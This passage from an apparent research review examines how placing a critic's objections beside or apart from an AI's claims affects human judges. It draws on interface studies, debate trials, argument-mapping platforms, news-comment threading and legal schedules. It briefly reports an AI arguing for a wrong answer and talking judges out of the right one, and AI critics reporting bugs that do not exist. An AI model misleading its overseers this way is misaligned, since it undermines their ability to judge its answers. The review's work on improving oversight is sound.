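Text-End resembles a block layout, and Sentence-End and Between-Line resemble interleaving. The three local layouts (Sentence-End, Between-Line and Click-to-Show) all reduced scrolling during the first reading. Readers found comments easier to reach in Sentence-End and Between-Line than in the Text-End list, and they rated Click-to-Show as more physically demanding. But task accuracy and completion time did not differ significantly between layouts. Preferences also varied, as some readers valued having the comment next to the sentence and others found visible comments disruptive.

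This is weak evidence against a large effect of placement. A study in which 24 people each use both layouts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and is less likely to detect smaller ones. The participants were also reading articles rather than judging whether an AI was right, and nobody replied to the comments. Chen and colleagues describe a similar outcome for TaggedComments, an earlier system for software tutorials. People who could pin comments to the relevant place found the comments more useful and easier to locate, but performed no better at the task.

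Interleaving also requires matching each comment to the sentence it addresses. In their project, a language model placed 52% of 200 comments correctly, and training on 800 examples raised the figure to 82%. At that rate, an interleaved page with twenty objections would have three or four in the wrong place. A sound objection under the wrong claim looks like a mistake by the critic, and the claim it should have challenged goes unanswered. Having critics quote the sentence they are attacking would prevent most of these misplacements, though not for objections that apply to several claims.

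*AnchoredAI* (2025) compared AI feedback attached to passages of a draft with feedback in a chat window. Writers with attached comments made more targeted revisions and felt more in control of the text, but used somewhat more mental effort. Chat differs from margin comments in many ways besides distance from the text, and the study measured revision rather than the accuracy of verdicts. The targeted revisions suggest that people act on a comment where they find it, though whether this helps depends on the comment.

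A third approach keeps the information roughly the same and changes how people can search it. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built an interface for examining thousands of answers and explanations that a model had given about images. One screen shows a map with a dot for every answer, graphs of three automatic quality scores, and panels with the evidence behind each score. One panel shows questions based on the explanation's visual claims, with a second model's answers to them from the image. Clicking a dot or selecting a range of scores brings up the matching examples. The comparison interface was a sortable table with the same kinds of information.

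Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners spent ten minutes with each interface. They flagged an average of 2.44 problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the table, a difference that was just significant (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). They opened about the same number of examples in both. ExCritique's filters let people look for suspicious combinations of scores, which may have mattered more than the panel arrangement. Hossain and colleagues counted whatever participants considered a problem and did not check whether they were right, so the result measures how readily people raise concerns, which an interface could increase without making people more discerning.

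### Before or after the judge's own answer

A designer can also choose when objections appear. If judges must answer before they see any criticism, they have to think about the question for themselves. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others (2021) in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to make a decision before seeing it. That research covered advice in general, so we can't tell from it what happens when the advice is an objection with a reply under it.

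The two debate trials cannot show whether giving a first answer changes the final verdict, because every judge in both gave one. The results from Rahman and colleagues do hint at a likely trade-off. In consultancy, judges whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one 41% of the time if they were not confident in it, against 27% if they were very confident. Confident judges also corrected fewer of their mistakes, 42% against 54% for unconfident judges. If writing down an answer makes people more committed to it, answering first should make judges more likely to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong. But the judges were not assigned their levels of confidence, and the confident ones may have known more.

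Asking judges to answer before they see the objections is also hard to combine with an interleaved page, which shows the first objection before the judge has finished reading the AI's case. A designer could hide the objections until the judge has answered, then reveal each one next to the claim it disputes. A trial comparing that page with an ordinary block layout would change both when judges see the objections and how far the objections are from the claims. To separate the two effects, the trial would need a third group that answers first and then sees the objections in a block.

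### A wrong objection in a good position

An objection placed directly under a claim is hard to miss, which is a risk when the objection is false. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, a lone AI arguing for the wrong answer talked people out of the right one in half of the sessions. AI critics of computer code also report bugs that don't exist. If placement can make a correct label on a news headline more effective, it may do the same for a false objection.

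Other results point the other way. In Chen and colleagues' study, moving comments next to the sentences they addressed did not measurably change accuracy, although a small study could miss a change. Placing an objection next to its claim may also help a judge notice that the objection misreads the claim. In the ExCritique trial, participants who could see how a score was produced often disputed it. They noticed that one score gave credit for naming objects unrelated to the question, and that another removed words needed to compare two answers. However, these participants were specialists asked to look for questionable scores.

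Whether an objection gets a reply probably matters more than where it appears. Judges gave up right answers far less often when a second AI defended those answers. If that result holds up, the riskiest layout puts a critic's objections under the claims and leaves no room for replies. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever writes a critique of a scientific paper should not also turn it into a recommendation, and that a second evaluator should check the critique's evidence before it counts towards the decision. This is an argument from principle about reviewing papers, but it agrees with DeepMind's finding that people use evidence better when it comes without a verdict.

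No trial has tested the same false objection on people both beside its claim and in a separate list. Such a trial would need right answers with false objections and wrong answers with true ones. If half of the judges reject a right answer when the false objection is in a list, detecting a rise to 60% when the objection is beside the claim would take about 385 independent verdicts per layout. The wrong answers would need roughly as many again.

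## Field evidence from discussion platforms and tribunals

Some discussion websites place each objection under the claim it disputes, and some courts and arbitrators do the same with tables. Researchers have measured how much people write on these websites, how politely, and whether they come back, but have hardly ever measured whether readers reach the right conclusion. This is partly because people mostly use the sites to argue about questions with no agreed answer.

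### Three places for an objection

Kialo is a debate website where users build a tree of claims under a thesis. Users must attach each new claim to an existing one, as a reason for it (a pro) or against it (a con). Other users can edit the tree and vote on how much impact each claim has. In the footbridge dispute, "repair it" would be the thesis and the inspection report (C1) one of its pros. The objection that nobody looked under the deck (O1) would be a con of C1, and the reply about the drone film (R1) a con of O1. A reader who opens C1 sees O1 beneath it, but must also open O1 to find R1.

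The Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein developed at MIT, has stricter rules. *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023) describes how a post gets onto its map. The writer splits the post into single points and labels each one as a question, an idea (a possible answer) or an argument for or against something. The writer then looks through the map and places each point on the branch where it belongs. A moderator checks the labels and positions before other users can see, rate and answer the post. On screen, the map is an indented list of titles that open with a click, so it looks more like an interleaved page than a diagram with arrows.

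Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, based their platform on the ordinary list of pros and cons. A ConsiderIt user reads a neutral description of a proposal and moves a slider to show support or opposition. An empty list below the slider has one column for pros and one for cons, and the margins show four pros and four cons by other people. The user can copy any of these into the list, and a new one then takes its place in the margin. Users can also write their own points, in up to 140 characters plus an optional longer explanation. A second slider lets them record a change of mind.

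ConsiderIt does not link a point to its rebuttal in these columns. Kriplean and colleagues describe a scenario, pieced together from the behaviour of real users, in which a voter adds the con that the legislature might extend a proposed income tax to the middle class within two years. He later finds a pro that answers this con, since voters would have to approve any extension, but only because he keeps browsing. On such a page, R1 would appear in the same column as C1, as if it were separate support for repair.

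### Kialo's impact votes

Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, used Kialo to test whether the claims above an argument help to predict its rating. They collected more than 47,000 claims on 741 topics and kept the 7,386 that had at least five votes and fairly good agreement among voters. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict whether users had rated a claim's impact as low, medium or high.

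| What the model read | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common rating) | 24.6 |
| The claim alone | 51.5 |
| The claim and the one directly above it | 54.0 |
| The claim and up to three above it | 56.0 |

The gain was significant when three claims were added but not when only one was. Voters could see the whole chain when they voted, so they may well have taken it into account. But the chain also gives the model other clues, such as the topic. Claims under a highly rated claim tend to be rated highly too, and a simpler program that used only the votes on the claim above scored 46.6.

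Durmus and colleagues also noticed that the same claim sometimes had different ratings in different places. This is closer to evidence of a layout effect, though different people may have voted in each place. A proper test would show some voters the claim with its chain and others the claim alone. Even then, the votes would measure how strong an argument seems, not whether its claim is true.

Comparing Kialo's debates with those on an ordinary forum would not isolate the effect of layout, because people who choose a website that makes them sort their arguments may reason more carefully than others wherever they write.

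### The Deliberatorium against a forum

Two trials avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to the Deliberatorium or a forum. The first took place in 2012 in an online community within Italy's Democratic Party, which wanted to debate electoral reform. Klein, Spada and Paulson report that 640 volunteers joined four groups of 160, two for each platform. Of these, 373 logged in at least once and 194 wrote something during the three-week debate. The forum ran on the same software with the map removed.

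| Measure | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | | More than twice as many as in the forum |
| Average logins per user | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Moderators' work during the debate | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Work to turn the finished debate into a map | 160 hours | None |

The map had more arguments per idea than the forum but probably not more arguments overall. It had 78 ideas and the forum had 290, so its users would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forum's total. Some of the forum's ideas may also have been duplicates, which the map's rules did not allow.

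*Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that the map encouraged people to view and rate others' posts and reduced self-referential arguments, which people add to defend or explain their own ideas. The researchers counted this reduction as an improvement, but it might not be one in the oversight of AI. In the footbridge dispute, the AI's replies (R1, R2 and R3) all defend its own answer, and a judge who never saw them would think worse of a sound answer.

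People liked the forum better than the map. They found it easier to use and felt that they understood one another better there, although only 95 of them answered the survey. Quinto (2021), in *Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good*, found that visual aids improved users' experience of an argumentation platform up to a point, after which adding more made it worse. Despite this dissatisfaction, the map in the Italian trial kept its users about as well as the forum did. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) suggests that people may have kept using it because they knew they were taking part in research. They were also better educated than Italians in general, and all of them supported the same party.

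At the end, the participants voted on which electoral law they preferred. Klein, Spada and Paulson do not compare the votes on the two platforms. Such a comparison could show only whether the map had changed people's preferences, because no electoral law is correct in the way that a claim such as "the deck is rusty" can be.

The Italian posts were about half as toxic on the map as in the forum, but moderators had checked every map post before it appeared. The second trial, reported in *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025), had no moderation on either platform. Klein assigned more than 400 people, nearly all in the UK, to each platform and asked them to discuss eight newspaper articles. Google's Perspective software rated each post from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (very toxic). The average was 0.14 for the 812 posts on the map and 0.19 for the 915 in the forum, and posts above 0.3 were twice as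 common in the forum.

A reduction of about a quarter without moderators suggests that the map itself has some effect. Klein attributes this to incentives, since an extreme comment attracts attention in a long forum thread, while a map shows every point on a topic once, next to the others. The toxicity measure is crude, though. Klein reports that the software gave a low score to a sarcastic remark about a so-called expert and a high score to a sympathetic comment that repeated someone else's insult.

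This trial provides little evidence about the effect of display, because the forum also showed replies as an indented outline. The main difference was that map users had to write their posts as questions, answers or arguments, while forum users could write anything. Designers who present an AI's answer with a critic's objections can ask for short, polite, labelled points in any layout, so the benefit Klein measured may be available without a map.

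### The work of keeping a map in order

The Italian moderators did most of their 42 hours of work in the first week, while people were learning the rules. Participedia compares those 42 hours with 163 for the forum, but the forum's figure includes 160 hours that moderators spent afterwards turning the forum into a map. Those 160 hours are unnecessary if readers are content with the forum as it stands.

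The burden seemed to vary across earlier tests. On the website Management Exchange, Klein describes a debate about biofuels at the University of Naples, in which 220 master's students wrote nearly 2,000 posts in three weeks. About two thirds of the posts were correctly structured at first, rising to about 85% by the end. Two part-time moderators were enough, and experts judged the resulting map of the debate to be remarkably comprehensive. However, the test had no comparison forum, and a comprehensive map can still contain false claims.

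Gürkan, Iandoli and colleagues (2010), in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, studied 160 people who used an argument map and produced about 5,000 posts in three weeks. They found that the map needed substantial moderation. Users also held many conversations outside it, possibly because the format left no room for ordinary discussion. If someone qualifies or concedes a claim in one of those conversations, a judge who reads only the map will miss it.

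Klein notes that tools for comparing the meaning of texts can mostly automate the search for duplicates. Placing posts is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues used a trained model to attach comments to sentences, and it made mistakes slightly more often than the Naples students did by the end, although the tasks were different.

### ConsiderIt in an election

Kriplean and colleagues tested ConsiderIt in public before Washington State's 2010 election, when voters decided on nine ballot measures. The site had 8,813 visitors, of whom 468 took a position on at least one measure. Users put at least one point in 678 of their lists and left 503 empty.

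Of the 678 lists, 41% contained both a pro and a con, rising to 53% among lists with two or more points. The researchers also looked at 599 cases in which a user who had taken a side copied points from other users who had also taken a side. In a third of these cases, at least one point came from someone on the opposite side. The site did not show authors' political views, which may have made it easier to accept their points.

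These figures are encouraging for a heated election, but Kriplean and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge they cannot say whether the two columns caused the balance. Users had also chosen to visit a site that asked them to weigh both sides. In the survey after the election, 25 of about 54 respondents said they had changed their position on at least one measure, and 14 of those said they had switched sides. It is not known whether these changes led to better decisions.

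The site also ranked points, and so decided which ones people would see first. One part of the ranking rewarded points that appealed to people with different opinions. The software divided users into seven groups, from strong opponents to strong supporters. For each group it calculated a, the number of users who had added the point to their lists divided by the number who had seen it:

```
p              = a / (sum of a over all seven groups)
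diverse appeal = − sum of p × log7(p) over all seven groups
```

A point scores 1 if all seven groups add it at the same rate and 0 if only one group adds it. A point that two groups add equally and the others ignore scores 0.36. The final ranking gave equal weight to this score, the share of all viewers who added the point, and the number who did. This ranking can help identify common ground, but it would also promote a false claim that both sides believed.

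Users struggled most with deciding which claims to trust. At least half of the points included something a reader could have checked, such as a number or a statement about the text of a measure. Seeing a pro and a con side by side showed users that people disagreed but did not help them find out who was right. The researchers proposed attaching sources to individual points.

### Threaded and flat comments

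News websites have made a simpler change, from listing comments in the order they were posted to using threads, which put replies under the comments they answer. *The Guardian* switched in late 2012. *Threading is Sticky* (Budak, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.25 million comments from before and after. Before the switch, about 22% of new commenters posted again within 30 days. This share fell to 20% around the time of the switch, when many users were complaining about it, and then rose to 24%. The share of comments that replied to other comments began to grow by about one percentage point every four days, mainly in sections where it had been low. Civility did not change significantly.

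Reciprocity, which measures how far users who receive replies also write back, fell immediately. One version of the measure dropped from 0.43 to about 0.34. But at Menéame, a Spanish site for sharing and discussing news, reciprocity rose abruptly when the site adopted threads in January 2015 and grew faster afterwards, according to a study of 5.4 million comments (Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner, 2017, *To Thread or Not to Thread*).

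The difference in layout could explain this. Menéame showed the whole tree, with each reply under the comment it answered. *The Guardian* had only one level of replies, listed them by time and hid all but the first few. Budak and colleagues point out that users who wanted attention did better by answering a fresh comment than by writing back to someone who had answered them. In the footbridge dispute, a *Guardian*-style page would show O1 under C1 but might hide R1 further down the same list. A designer who wants judges to see the AI's replies should therefore give those replies their own visible place, as Menéame did.

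That explanation is only a guess based on two websites with different users and subjects. Neither study had a control group that kept flat comments, although the *Guardian*'s sections did not all change on the same day. Aragón and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with chat software in which conversations were more coherent with threads but people preferred the flat display, much as the Italian party members preferred the forum to the map.

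All of these results concern what people write, and neither study measured what readers believed. Threads led *Guardian* readers to write more replies, so the new layout changed the text as well as its arrangement. An overseer can instruct an AI to answer every objection, but still needs to know how the layout affects the reader.

### Tables with a column for the ruling

Courts and arbitrators read disputes in order to decide them, which makes them closer to the judge of an AI's answer. In English construction cases, the parties often fill in a Scott schedule, a table named after a judge who dealt with technical disputes. Each row covers one alleged defect. The claimant describes it and says what the repair will cost, the defendant answers in the next columns, and the judge can use the last column for a ruling. If the council sued the builder of its footbridge, the schedule might begin like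 this:

| Item | Council's complaint | Builder's answer | Council's figure | Builder's figure | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rust under the deck | Only on the surface | £9,000 | £1,000 | |
| 2 | Loose railing | Admitted | £400 | £400 | |
| 3 | Cracked step | The council's lorry cracked it | £700 | £0 | |

A Redfern schedule, named after the arbitrator Alan Redfern, serves a similar purpose in international arbitration when one party wants documents from the other. One column lists the documents, the next explains why they matter, and a third contains the other party's objections. A column for a reply may come before the one for the tribunal's decision. A critic of the AI's answer could use a row in such a schedule to ask for the complete drone film.

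Both tables are interleaved layouts, which suit disputes that divide into separate decisions. In the Scott schedule above, the judge can rule on the railing without considering the rust, and the damages are the sum of the rows, so a mistake about the cracked step costs one party at most £700. The claims about whether to repair the bridge cannot be added up this way, because a rusted deck alone would decide the matter. For questions that decide a whole case, such as who was responsible for a collapse, lawyers still present connected arguments in writing and in speeches. An overseer could likewise use a table for separate factual claims and continuous text for the argument that joins them.

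Because of the last column, the judge also can't skip a row and tends to settle each point before reading the next, so a schedule changes both the layout and when the judge decides.

### Experts who testify together

In a traditional English-style trial, each side's expert testifies and is cross-examined while that side presents its case. The second expert may not appear until days after the first, so the judge hears the two opinions in separate blocks. With concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers call hot-tubbing, the experts testify together. Australian courts and tribunals did much to develop the practice, and the English civil procedure rules have provided for it since 2013.

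The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. The judge turns the disagreements into an agenda. At the hearing, each expert gives an opinion on the first item and comments on the other's, and may be allowed to question the other directly. The lawyers can also ask questions before everyone moves on to the next item. If two engineers disagreed about the footbridge, the judge would hear both on the rust before either discussed how long the repair would last.

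Supporters of concurrent evidence say that it makes disagreements easier to understand and saves time in court. Critics worry that the more confident expert will dominate the discussion, a risk that also arises when a persuasive AI argues with a weaker one. However, concurrent evidence changes much more than the order of testimony. The joint statement removes points that nobody disputes, the judge takes a more active part, and each expert has to answer a colleague who knows the subject.

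The case for schedules and concurrent evidence rests mainly on professional experience. Evaluations of concurrent evidence have relied largely on the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts, and there appears to be no controlled study of whether either practice leads to more correct decisions. Mock trials could at least test whether these practices change decisions, as they have done for the order of evidence. Court records would be less useful because judges choose these procedures for cases that seem to suit them, so a lower rate of successful appeals could reflect the kind of case rather than the procedure. An appeal court may also leave a mistaken finding of fact in place, since it usually does not hear the witnesses again.
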